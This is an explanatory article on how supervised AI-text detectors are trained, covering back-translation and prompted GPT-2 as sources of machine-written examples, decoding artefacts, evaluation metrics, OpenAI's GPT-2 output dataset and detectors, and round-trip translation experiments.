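# Back-translation and prompted GPT-2 as sources of training text for AI-text detectors

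## How detectors learn, and why their builders make machine-written examples

An AI-text detector is a program that labels text as human-written or machine-written. Most of the accurate ones are supervised, which means that their builders train them on a large collection of labeled texts. Human-written texts are easy to find, but the builders usually have to produce the machine-written ones themselves by running a generator (any model or service that produces text) and keeping its output.

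Two of the cheapest ways to make machine-written examples are back-translation, in which software translates a human text into another language and back again, and prompted generation, in which a language model continues a given opening without further training. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, was a common choice for prompted generation. Only experiments can show whether training on the resulting text makes a better detector.

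### From labelled text to a verdict

The usual starting point is a pretrained text encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. It learned to guess words hidden in a huge body of ordinary text from the words on either side. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but was trained on about ten times as much text. DeBERTa stores what each word is and where it stands as separate sets of numbers. These networks are small by current standards. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark of many kinds of detector, lists the standard versions at 110 to 184 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

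Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, turn the encoder RoBERTa into a detector by adding a single linear layer on top. The layer converts the numbers that the encoder computes for a special marker at the start of the text into a probability *p* that the text is machine-written. Fine-tuning then adjusts every parameter, including the encoder's, to reduce a penalty on labelled examples. The penalty is −log *p* for a machine-written text and −log(1 − *p*) for a human-written one. If *p* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for a machine-written text and 2.30 for a human-written one, so confident mistakes change the network most. Baidya and colleagues needed only one pass through the training data.

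This simple method is hard to beat. On a benchmark of peer reviews, Shen and colleagues' detector caught every review written by GPT-4o at a setting that wrongly flags one human review in a thousand. The specialised detector that came with the benchmark caught 63.5%. If a more elaborate design adds so little, a detector's accuracy depends more on its training text.

Finally, the detector compares *p* with a threshold, such as 0.5, and calls the text machine-written if *p* is at least that high. A university worried about false accusations could raise the threshold to 0.99 and accept that the detector will miss more machine-written text.

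### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 texts, of which 900 are human-written, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged as machine-written | Passed as human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

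Accuracy in this example is 93.5%, but a program that called every text human-written would score 90%. Precision also depends on the mix of human-written and machine-written texts. If there were 900 machine-written texts instead of 100, and the detector had the same recall and false positive rate, precision would rise from 64% to 94%.

Macro-averaged F1 can mislead a reader comparing papers. It treats each class in turn as the one to find and averages the two F1 scores. *Detecting Generated Scientific Papers using an Ensemble of Transformer Models* (Glazkova and Glazkov, 2022) reports this variant. In the table above, F1 is 0.96 for the human class and 0.71 for the machine class, so the macro average is 0.84, well above the machine-class score.

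Unlike these numbers, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked machine-written text scores higher than a randomly picked human-written one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

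AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so it can be high even when the detector is useless in practice. Baidya and colleagues trained DeBERTa on a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, then tested it on a different collection, made up of explanations by Reddit users and answers by the model Mistral-7B. AUROC was 0.876, but accuracy was 57.3%. Machine answers scored 0.9997 on average and human answers 0.85, so the detector mostly ranked machine answers above human ones, but nearly all the answers scored above the threshold. Since the two classes were equal in size, the low accuracy means that the detector flagged roughly 85% of the human answers.

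Shen and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of 1% as well as AUROC. They used MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten sources and 27 generators, training on nine sources at a time and testing on the tenth. AUROC averaged 0.934 on the unfamiliar sources, not far below the 0.982 on sources the detector had trained on, but recall fell from 80% to 59%. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts from unfamiliar sources a probability of 0.95 or more of being machine-written.

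### Why the machine half has to be made

Text seldom comes with a reliable label saying whether a machine wrote it. Scientific papers are a fair test, since many journals require authors to declare AI use. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, but only 76 of the 75,000 papers they examined in full, all published since 2023, disclosed any use. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, according to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026).

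*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 64% of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, carried a disclosure statement, but 95 of them used the same one. Even a sincere note that a model helped polish the manuscript doesn't identify which sentences the model wrote, and a detector needs a label for each passage. Recent text can't safely be labeled human-written either. Shen and colleagues counted conference reviews as reliably human only up to 2022.

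New generators are the other difficulty. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) already complained in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that models were multiplying quickly and that the best were too large to run or cost money to query. The pace has not slowed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 29 October 2026. No detector built before that day had trained on its output.

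Detectors can miss more text from generators absent from their training data, but how much more varies a lot and is hard to predict. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on such generators. One missed 23.25% of the text from GPT-5.2 but only 0.76% of the text from DeepSeek V3.2. The other missed about 3.5% of each.

Builders rarely have equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts, and either class can be the larger one. The training set that Glazkova and Glazkov used, from a 2022 competition on detecting generated scientific papers, held 1,686 human-written excerpts and 3,664 machine-written ones. *SynSciPass* (2022), a dataset for a similar purpose, has 99,064 real passages and around 1,000 machine-written ones from each of eleven tools. Training on unbalanced data biases a detector toward the larger class, because that class contributes most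 of the penalty for errors during training.

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which repeats randomly chosen examples of the smaller class until the classes are equal in size. In the competition data, each human excerpt would appear a little over twice on average. This evens out the penalty but adds no information, because the detector still trains on the same 1,686 human excerpts. New machine-written text might contain something that the existing examples lack.

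### The two recipes

For back-translation, the builder uses translation software to turn a human text into another language, the pivot, and back again, then labels the result machine-written. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (2019) did this with 2,000 sentences from a corpus of short opinions, using French as the pivot, which gave a balanced set of 4,000. The method is attractive because topic, meaning and approximate length stay the same, so a detector cannot separate the classes by subject matter. Glazkova and Glazkov used Googletrans, a free tool that queries Google's translator. In the sample they print, a phrase about a "three-way catalyst efficiency monitoring system" keeps its sense, while "The present paper describes a new design" becomes "This article introduces the new design". The source sentence in that sample was itself machine-written, but the procedure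 is the same for human text.

For prompted generation, the builder gives GPT-2 the opening of a human text and has it continue. GPT-2 suits this because it only predicts the next word from the words so far. A decoding method, the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, turns those predictions into prose. Pu and colleagues cut human texts after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had each of their models continue to about 120. Glazkova and Glazkov capped the continuation at the length of the source text. Their sample shares its first ten words with the sentence about the catalyst, then describes a robot "named Panglopengus" that could "revolutionize healthcare delivery". The style and opening match the source, but the content can differ.

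OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI at first withheld that version over fears of misuse and released smaller ones, the smallest with 117 million parameters. It released the full model nine months later. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 could repeat itself, change topic abruptly and describe fires burning under water. It also noted that the model did poorly on highly technical subjects, which is a drawback for anyone using it to imitate scientific papers.

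Current generators are much larger than GPT-2. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as the largest GPT-2. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it uses 104 billion of them at a time, which is about 70 times the largest GPT-2's total. Moonshot AI's announcement ranked it behind the strongest proprietary models. A detector that has learned to spot GPT-2 by its repetitions may find few useful cues in text from such models.

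### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on these methods use "zero-shot" for three different things, sometimes within one paper.

In zero-shot generation, a model produces a kind of text it was not specifically trained to produce. Glazkova and Glazkov use the term for their GPT-2 continuations, and it means the same as prompted generation. The usage goes back to OpenAI's announcement, which applied "zero-shot" to tests on tasks for which GPT-2 had received no training data.

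Zero-shot detectors work without training on labelled examples. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) describes a simple version, in which a language model computes how probable a text is and the detector checks whether that figure is closer to the average for machine text or for human text. *DetectGPT* (2023) uses the observation that small rewordings tend to make generated text less probable under the model that produced it. On GPT-3's output it did about as well as supervised detectors of the time. Fine-tuned encoders did better in later tests by Baidya and colleagues, where RoBERTa reached an AUROC of about 0.97 even when its training and test texts came from different collections. Scoring text by its probability under GPT-2 and similar models gave about 0.91.

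Zero-shot generalisation is how well a detector trained on labelled text works on text from a generator absent from its training data, and this is the sense Pu and colleagues intend. Baidya and colleagues use "zero-shot" in this sense too, and also for asking a chatbot to judge a text without showing it any examples. Shen and colleagues extend the term further, to a classifier that OpenAI trained on labelled GPT-2 text in 2019, because later researchers applied it to new benchmarks without retraining it.

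### What added text can do to a detector

Extra machine-written training text can widen the range of text a detector recognises. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa to sort student theses and paper abstracts into human, machine and mixed, then tested it on essays for IELTS, an English-language exam. It classified 72.7% correctly, and 91.5% after some further training on such essays.

Variety alone helped much less. Their MAGE detector, trained on text from 27 generators, caught 3.8% of the machine-written text in the same collection of theses and abstracts at a false positive rate of 1%. Pooling several benchmarks helped, but a wide gap remained. Added text probably helps to the degree that it resembles the text the detector will be used on, which is a hard standard for a 2019 model or a free translator to meet.

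Added training text can also lead a detector to learn shortcuts. An artefact is any trace of how a text was produced, and it becomes a shortcut when it separates the classes in training but not in use. Length is the classic example, since chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones. Baidya and colleagues therefore paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count before training any detectors. Back-translation and prompted GPT-2 also leave artefacts. Glazkova and Glazkov's back-translated sample has stray spaces before the hyphens ("micro -control three -way"), and their GPT-2 sample breaks off mid-sentence at the length limit. A detector could score very well in training by relying on either artefact, yet learn nothing about current chatbots. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) similarly criticises many detectors trained on better material for relying on patterns specific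 to one generator or decoding method.

Finally, some labels can be wrong in effect, a problem called label noise. The French back-translation set from 2019 included sentences as short as "Cool.", which may well come back from French unchanged. Such a sentence then appears in the training data twice, labeled once as human and once as machine, and the detector's penalty is smallest when it gives the sentence a probability of one half. The translator usually changes something in longer passages, but if the changes are slight, the machine label is attached to what is still ordinary human prose. Training on these passages makes the detector rate human writing as more likely to be machine-written. This may be one reason when extra text fails to improve a detector, as happened in Glazkova and Glazkov's experiments.

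## OpenAI's GPT-2 output dataset: what a classifier finds in small-model text

Artefacts are easiest to study when someone publishes machine-written text in bulk and explains how they made it. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 in May 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-2-output-dataset* has 250,000 human-written documents from WebText, the collection of web pages on which GPT-2 trained. For each of the model's four sizes it adds 250,000 samples in which GPT-2 could pick any word and 250,000 in which it could pick only from its 40 likeliest next words. That makes two million machine-written training texts, with further sets of 5,000 for validation and testing. The four sizes have 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (OpenAI's first counts for the three smaller models were a little lower, and the file names still use them.)

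The human documents come from a part of WebText that OpenAI kept out of GPT-2's training. GPT-2 was trained on similar pages, so its samples resemble the human documents in subject and style, and a detector can't separate the two well by topic. GPT-2 also wrote its samples without a human opening to continue. A detector relies mostly on the model's weaknesses and the effects of the decoding method.

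### How a model picks the next word

At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The committee approved the" and the vocabulary has only five words. This table gives invented model probabilities and each word's chance of being chosen under several decoding methods, rounded to two decimal places.

| Next word | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
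|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plan | 0.40 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| budget | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| report | 0.15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.18 |
| merger | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| giraffe | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. The other methods pick a word at random and differ in how they adjust the probabilities first. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the "Model's probability" column also shows the probabilities under plain sampling. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which cuts "giraffe" from 5% to less than 1%.

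Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. With k = 2, it keeps "plan" and "budget", whose probabilities add up to 0.70, and divides each probability by 0.70. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, adds words from most to least likely until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.8, "plan" and "budget" fall short, so it also keeps "report", which brings the total to 0.85.

Nucleus sampling keeps more words when probability is spread widely and fewer when it is concentrated. If "plan" had a probability of 0.85, nucleus sampling would keep only "plan", while top-k would still keep a second word, however poor. Where a thousand words would fit about equally well, top-k with k = 40 discards 960 of them.

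### What each method leaves behind

Greedy decoding produces repetition. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the output as deterministic and repetitive when the temperature approaches zero. Once the model repeats a phrase, the most likely continuation is often the one that followed it last time, so the model repeats that too.

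Top-k sampling narrows the vocabulary. *Transformer and Hybrid Deep Learning Based Models for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024), drawing on work by Ippolito and colleagues, reports that it filled text with too many common words, which detectors spotted easily. Every word in a top-k 40 sample was among GPT-2's 40 most likely choices at that point. Human writers regularly use words outside the 40, so if a passage of several hundred words contains no such word, that is close to proof that a machine wrote it.

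Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 has the opposite problem because it keeps the whole vocabulary, including thousands of words that make no sense in the context. Each is very unlikely, but their probabilities add up. If senseless words held 1% of the probability at each step, a sample of 510 tokens would contain about five of them, and fewer than one sample in a hundred would contain none. GPT-2 also has to continue the text after each senseless word, which may be one reason its topics wander.

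Nucleus sampling excludes most of the improbable, senseless words without fixing the number of candidate words in advance, so its text shows fewer traces of such words or of a fixed cutoff.

The match between method and artefact is only rough, though. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes a dataset whose builders chose at random among four settings, from fully deterministic to "highly creative". They had to clean up repeated phrases and long runs of blank space, which they suspected came from weaker models running at *high* temperatures. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) compared 37 decoding configurations and found that different techniques leave different statistical signatures, for example in how often rare words appear. Adjusting only the repetition penalty took AUROC from near-perfect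 to null. This setting lowers the probability of words that the text has already used, so raising it can hide repetition, one of the best-known signs of machine text.

The detector in Schmaltz's *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019), called BLADE, trains on labels for whole sentences but can identify which words led to a classification. It was reasonably good at detecting GPT-2 text similar to its training data. Schmaltz then used BLADE to filter what GPT-2 could generate, deliberately removing the signs of machine generation, and detection of the remaining sentences fell to chance. The experiments were small and assume that the writer has access to the detector, but Schmaltz concluded that a detector relying on surface patterns is unlikely to be reliable against someone who has both the generator and the detector.

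### Traces of prompting and processing

Prompted generation adds artefacts unrelated to word choice, such as the mid-sentence ending in Glazkova and Glazkov's sample. GPT-2 also learned a special marker that separates documents. If the builder's code keeps generating text after the model produces this marker, an unrelated second text follows the first. The sample will also contain a string that no human author would type if the code prints the marker. Many tokens include the space before a word, so careless code for joining them can leave doubled spaces or a space before a comma.

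Most of these have simple remedies. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, prompted models with the first ten words of a news article and let them write up to 200 tokens. They then cut both the machine version and the original to 500 characters and discarded any pair in which the machine text was shorter, so both classes break off abruptly at the same length.

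For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a benchmark of Kazakh text, Ozaman (2026) cut every text after its last complete sentence, standardized quotation marks, dashes and spaces across both classes, and removed formatting symbols, invisible characters and titles standing alone on the first line. The machine texts were still shorter than the human ones, with a median of 153 words against 175, and 18.5% of them had fewer than 120 words, against 0.5% of the human texts. At its default threshold, a DeBERTa-type detector trained on this material flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. Ozaman attributes this partly to the imbalance in length.

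### How well the 2019 detectors did

Solaiman and colleagues began with a simple classifier, a logistic regression on counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words, with less weight on those that appear in most documents. Half of the test texts were machine-written, so guessing would score 50%. On plain samples at a temperature of 1, accuracy was 88% for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. On top-k 40 samples, it was 97% and 93% respectively.

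This classifier doesn't model grammar or meaning, so its much better performance on top-k text is good evidence that the narrowed vocabulary makes the text detectable. It also outperformed a method in which Solaiman and colleagues used the largest GPT-2 to compute how probable each text was and set a threshold on the result. That method identified top-k 40 samples with 83% to 85% accuracy, which fell to 76% when they fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and left the detecting model unchanged.

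In the experiments by Ippolito and colleagues, which Solaiman and colleagues discuss, human raters showed the opposite pattern to classifiers and found top-k text harder to recognise than nucleus or plain samples. Top-k text reads well because it puts common words in sensible places, and readers don't notice that uncommon words are missing.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa raised accuracy on the largest GPT-2 to about 95%. It also did consistently better than fine-tuning a GPT-2 of similar size as the detector, perhaps because RoBERTa reads the words on both sides of each position. The most useful experiment then swapped the decoding methods. Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on text from one combination of model size and decoding method and tested it on all the others, using 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts of 510 tokens each time. These are the accuracies for detectors trained and tested on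 the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training samples | Tested on temperature 1 | Tested on top-k 40 | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 40 | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-k text is 99.1% accurate on top-k text but performs poorly on text sampled at temperature 1. Its top-k accuracy means that it wrongly flagged at most about 2% of the human documents, so nearly all its mistakes on temperature-1 text must be machine texts that it let through. By that arithmetic, it caught no more than about 2% of the temperature-1 machine texts. It seems to have learned that machine text lacks unusual words, but temperature-1 text has many.

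Training on nucleus samples lowers accuracy on top-k text by three points but avoids the collapse in accuracy. Part of the reason may be that Solaiman and colleagues drew p at random between 0.8 and 1.0 for these samples. Nucleus sampling at p = 1.0 is the same as plain sampling, while at 0.8 it excludes many unlikely tokens, so the training set covered a range of sampling behaviour. They also found that mixing samples from several decoding methods improved accuracy on other methods and on text from the fine-tuned model.

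Generator size mattered less, at least between the larger models. A detector trained on nucleus text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 97.9% on that model and 95.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A detector trained on the largest model scored between 96.0% and 96.9% on nucleus text from all four sizes. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that training on a larger GPT-2 transfers well to smaller ones, while training on a smaller GPT-2 hurts accuracy on larger ones. This is a drawback of choosing a small model to save compute.

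Accuracy also depended on text length, passing 90% only at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words. Training on texts of random length helped a good deal with short texts.

### When the subject changes

In most of these tests the human and machine texts came from the same kind of web page as the training data. Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, tested detectors on GPT-2 text about other subjects. As the adversary, they fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on scientific abstracts, most of them biomedical, and had it write new ones. The defender can't see the adversary's model, so they fine-tuned a second GPT-2 of the same size on abstracts from another collection, covering biomedicine, physics or both. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on real abstracts and this second model's imitations, and again on a few abstracts from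 the adversary's side that an expert had labelled. The test set had 1,000 real and 1,000 generated abstracts.

Without the expert's labels, the detector was only 54% to 67% accurate, depending on how many abstracts it trained on, even when the defender's abstracts were biomedical too. Training only on 10,000 labelled abstracts from the adversary's side gave 92%.

A small number of new samples made up most of the difference. With 1,000 of the defender's own biomedical abstracts and 100 expert-labelled ones, accuracy reached 89%. Half of each set was real, so the 100 included only 50 new GPT-2 abstracts. Labelled abstracts alone gave 68% with 100 and 80% with 1,000, so adding the defender's own abstracts to the first 100 helped more than adding 900 labelled ones. This is the clearest case in which GPT-2 text helps a detector, and it helps because the text the detector has to identify also comes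 from GPT-2.

The benefit had a limit. These are the accuracies with 100 labelled abstracts and different amounts of home-made text:

| Home-made abstracts | Biomedical | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 78% |
| 500 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 66% |

The top row looks like noise, since there is no obvious reason for physics to be the better preparation. The pattern is clearer further down. A thousand physics abstracts helped a biomedical detector, but 10,000 left it at 62%, below the 68% it reached with the labelled abstracts alone. The detector had presumably learned the differences between real and generated physics so firmly that 100 examples couldn't change it. RoBERTa recovered better when Rodriguez and colleagues first gave it extra training on unlabelled scientific text. That version reached 91% with 100 labels after biomedical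 preparation, but needed 500 labels to reach 91% after physics preparation.

The two sides differed in sampling temperature as well as subject. The adversary's model sampled at 1.0 and the defender's at 0.8, and the results from OpenAI's dataset suggest that a detector trained on the lower-temperature text would miss some of the higher-temperature text. Rodriguez and colleagues also ran a version with paragraphs from the body of biomedical papers, in which the two models trained on separate parts of one large collection. In that version, 10,000 paragraphs the defender generated gave 93% with no labels. If the temperatures differed in that experiment too, as the general set-up implies, the source of the text matters more than the temperature.

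Another experiment looked for whole papers in which some paragraphs had been replaced with GPT-2 text. Each paper's score was the probability that at least one paragraph was machine-written, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − s) over all paragraphs, where s is the detector's probability for each one. This score rises with the number of paragraphs, so a human paper of 40 paragraphs, each with s = 0.02, gets a score of 0.55. The score found nearly all the altered papers, but its precision was only 55% to 56% on a half-and-half mix, where flagging every paper would give 50%. Most false alarms came from short paragraphs. Ignoring paragraphs under 1,000 characters raised accuracy to 98% for fully generated papers, but found only 37% of papers with a single generated paragraph, because the filter often removed that paragraph.

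### OpenAI's detector on newer models

OpenAI trained a RoBERTa detector on the output of the largest GPT-2 model, and anyone can still download it in a base or large version. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues counted more than 159,000 downloads of the base version in the three months before May 2024. OpenAI trained a second detector, easily confused with this one, on text from 34 language models (*SOGPTSpotter*, 2026) and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

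Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on English text from five newer generators using *DetectZoo*, a toolkit that runs many detectors under the same conditions. The table shows AUROC. The news items are in the style of BBC articles, and the stories answer prompts from a Reddit forum.

| Generator | News, base | News, large | Stories, base | Stories, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
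| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The figures of 0.30 and 0.31 are worse than guessing, which means the large detector usually rated a story by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as *more* human than a story by a person. Llama-3 is a clear exception, which shows that something learned from GPT-2 can apply to a later model. All five generators date from 2024 or earlier.

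The result also depends on how the tester obtained the text. In another of Ebrahimi and colleagues' test suites, the base version scored 0.92 on news by ChatGPT, far above its 0.62 for GPT-3.5, although the two names refer to much the same models. It scored only 0.45 on biomedical text by ChatGPT in the same suite. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reports about 0.71 for the base version and 0.78 for the large version on text that models wrote outright. The base version scored 0.60 on text that models had only polished.

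The detector does worse or no better on two benchmarks in other languages, but it was never trained for what they test. *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese text from nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. The base version's AUROC averaged 0.65 on film reviews, 0.49 on news and 0.43 on academic writing. On Ozaman's Kazakh texts, its AUROC was 0.65, and at the default threshold it flagged 19.6% of the machine passages and 11.8% of the human ones. It flagged 22.7% of the human-written student reports and essays, a higher rate than for machine text.

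Qing and colleagues then trained the detector further on text from seven of their nine models. On academic writing by GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.96 for the base version and from 0.40 to 0.99 for the large one. Both versions also improved on Chinese answers from a separate benchmark, where the base version rose from 0.61 to 0.82 on answers by ChatGPT but only from 0.64 to 0.65 on answers by the older model davinci-003. So the RoBERTa network can handle newer text once it has been trained on enough of it. It is unclear whether its earlier training on GPT-2 helped, because Qing and colleagues started from OpenAI's detector and not from a fresh copy of RoBERTa.

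## The KDDI Research experiments on round-trip translation

Back-translated text has fainter machine traces than GPT-2 output, because translation software only rewords what a person wrote, while GPT-2 generates all of its text. KDDI Research, the laboratory of a Japanese telecoms company, measured the traces in back-translated text with university co-authors in two papers, published in 2019 and 2021. The researchers wanted to catch machine translation that people use for plagiarism or fake reviews. They used round trips both to produce machine-written examples and, within a detector, to test suspicious texts.

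### One sentence, three round trips

The 2019 paper *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* follows one sentence from the European Parliament's proceedings, in which the speaker promises to present a viewpoint on some new rules. Google's translator converted the sentence into French and back into English. "When" became "Once", "suitable" became "appropriate", "happy" became "pleased" and "viewpoint to you" became "point of view". A second round trip only changed "pleased" back to "happy", and a third changed nothing.

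For comparison, the researchers had Google translate the Parliament's French version of the same sentence into English. When they translated this English text into French and back, only its first word changed, again from "When" to "Once".

Text that Google has already translated changes less on a round trip, probably because the software produces much the same wording for a given meaning every time. A person's sentence differs from that wording in many places, and the first round trip changes most of them, leaving few for a later trip. How much a text changes on a round trip is therefore evidence of whether it has been machine-translated before.

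### Measuring the change with BLEU

The researchers measured the change with BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a score that other researchers introduced in 2002 to compare a machine translation with a human one. BLEU takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in one text and finds what share of them also occur in the other, never counting a run more often than the other text contains it. It then combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

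BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the scored text is shorter than the other one. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the scored text and r the length of the other, so a translator can't score well by leaving out the hard parts. These are the counts for the two sentences above, ignoring punctuation:

| Runs that match after a round trip | Human sentence | Sentence Google had already translated |
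|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 21 of 28 | 24 of 25 |
| 2 words | 17 of 27 | 23 of 24 |
| 3 words | 13 of 26 | 22 of 23 |
| 4 words | 10 of 25 | 21 of 22 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The detector receives seven numbers for each text: the four shares, and the combined scores for runs of up to two, three and four words. It doesn't receive the words themselves, so it can't rely on topic or vocabulary. A simple classifier, such as a support vector machine, uses these numbers to label the text.

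The first experiment used 2,000 sentence pairs from the Parliament's proceedings, with the English half as human text and Google's translation of the French half as machine text. The researchers trained on 70% of the sentences and tested on the remaining 30%. For the other two experiments, they back-translated the short opinions from film reviews through French or Japanese. The table gives the best accuracy among four classifiers.

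| Machine-written half | Detector uses the same pivot | Detector uses another pivot | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| French translated into English | 75.0% | 65.6% (Spanish) | 62.8% |
| Reviews back-translated through French | 83.4% | 71.0% (Spanish) | 66.7% |
| Reviews back-translated through Japanese | 80.6% | 65.2% (Chinese) | 66.1% |

When the pivot language is unknown, the detector loses 9 to 15 points, and in the Japanese case it does slightly worse than the best earlier method. The experiments also used Google's translator to make every text and run every test, which is the easiest case for the method.

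### A translator absent from training

In *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021) addressed the case where the translator is unknown. They fine-tuned a separate BERT for each combination of translator and pivot language, using texts paired with their round-trip translations. Their system, TSRT, round-trips a new text through every combination and counts the edits needed to turn the text into each result. It then classifies the text with the BERT for the combination that required the fewest edits.

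The experiments used 11,748 film reviews averaging 19 words, with 9,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and the rest for testing. The reviews were translated with Google's translator and with Fairseq, Facebook's winning entry in a 2019 translation contest. When the test text came from the same translator and pivot language as the training text, TSRT was 85.2% to 90.2% accurate, against 72.9% to 86.8% for a BERT that read only the text. On reviews that Google had translated through Russian, accuracy rose with length, from 83.3% for reviews under ten words to 97.0% for those of 30 words or more. Fourteen people who judged 100 of the reviews were right 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

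The paper's headline result is 86.9% accuracy on a "strange" translator, against 77.9% for the best rival. The comparison is unfair, because TSRT's training data included the test setting, Google through Russian, and the rivals' data did not. A separate experiment in the same paper shows what happens without it. All the detectors in this table face reviews that Google translated through Russian:

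| Training text | TSRT | BERT on the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Russian | 90.2% | 85.2% |
| Google, German | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| Fairseq, Russian | 70.2% | 75.5% |

On an unfamiliar pairing, comparing the text with its round trip made the detector worse than a plain BERT. The right-hand column matters more to anyone adding back-translated text to a training set. In that column, changing the pivot lowers the score by about 7 points and changing the translator lowers it by about 10, so something in the wording does carry over from one translator to another.

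### What translation does to the wording

Part of what carries over is a preference for common words. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, trained several kinds of translation system on the Parliament's proceedings and compared their output with the human translations. The English word "picture" can be translated into Spanish as "imagen", "visión", "foto" and several other words. Every system used "imagen", already the most frequent translation, more often than the human translators did, and the rarest alternatives disappeared.

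This happens because a translation system normally looks for the most probable wording. If human translators choose one word 60% of the time and split the other 40% among five alternatives, the system will choose the first word nearly every time unless the context favors another. Greedy decoding makes GPT-2 repetitive for a similar reason. *Machine Translationese* (2021) extends the explanation to grammar, where a system that doesn't distinguish between equally good variants tends to lose some word forms as well as synonyms.

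Vanmassenhove and colleagues measured how much vocabulary is lost in machine translation. The English half of their English–Spanish training data contained 113,692 different words. When a Transformer, the design behind current language models, translated the Spanish half into English, it used 40,629. A recurrent network, the older neural design, used 27,349. These figures exaggerate the loss because the systems treated each word as a unit, while most neural translators can build rare words from pieces. The gap is smaller on MTLD, a measure of variety that depends less on text length. On unseen text, MTLD was 97.1 for the human Spanish, 94.5 for the Transformer and 85.5 for the recurrent network.

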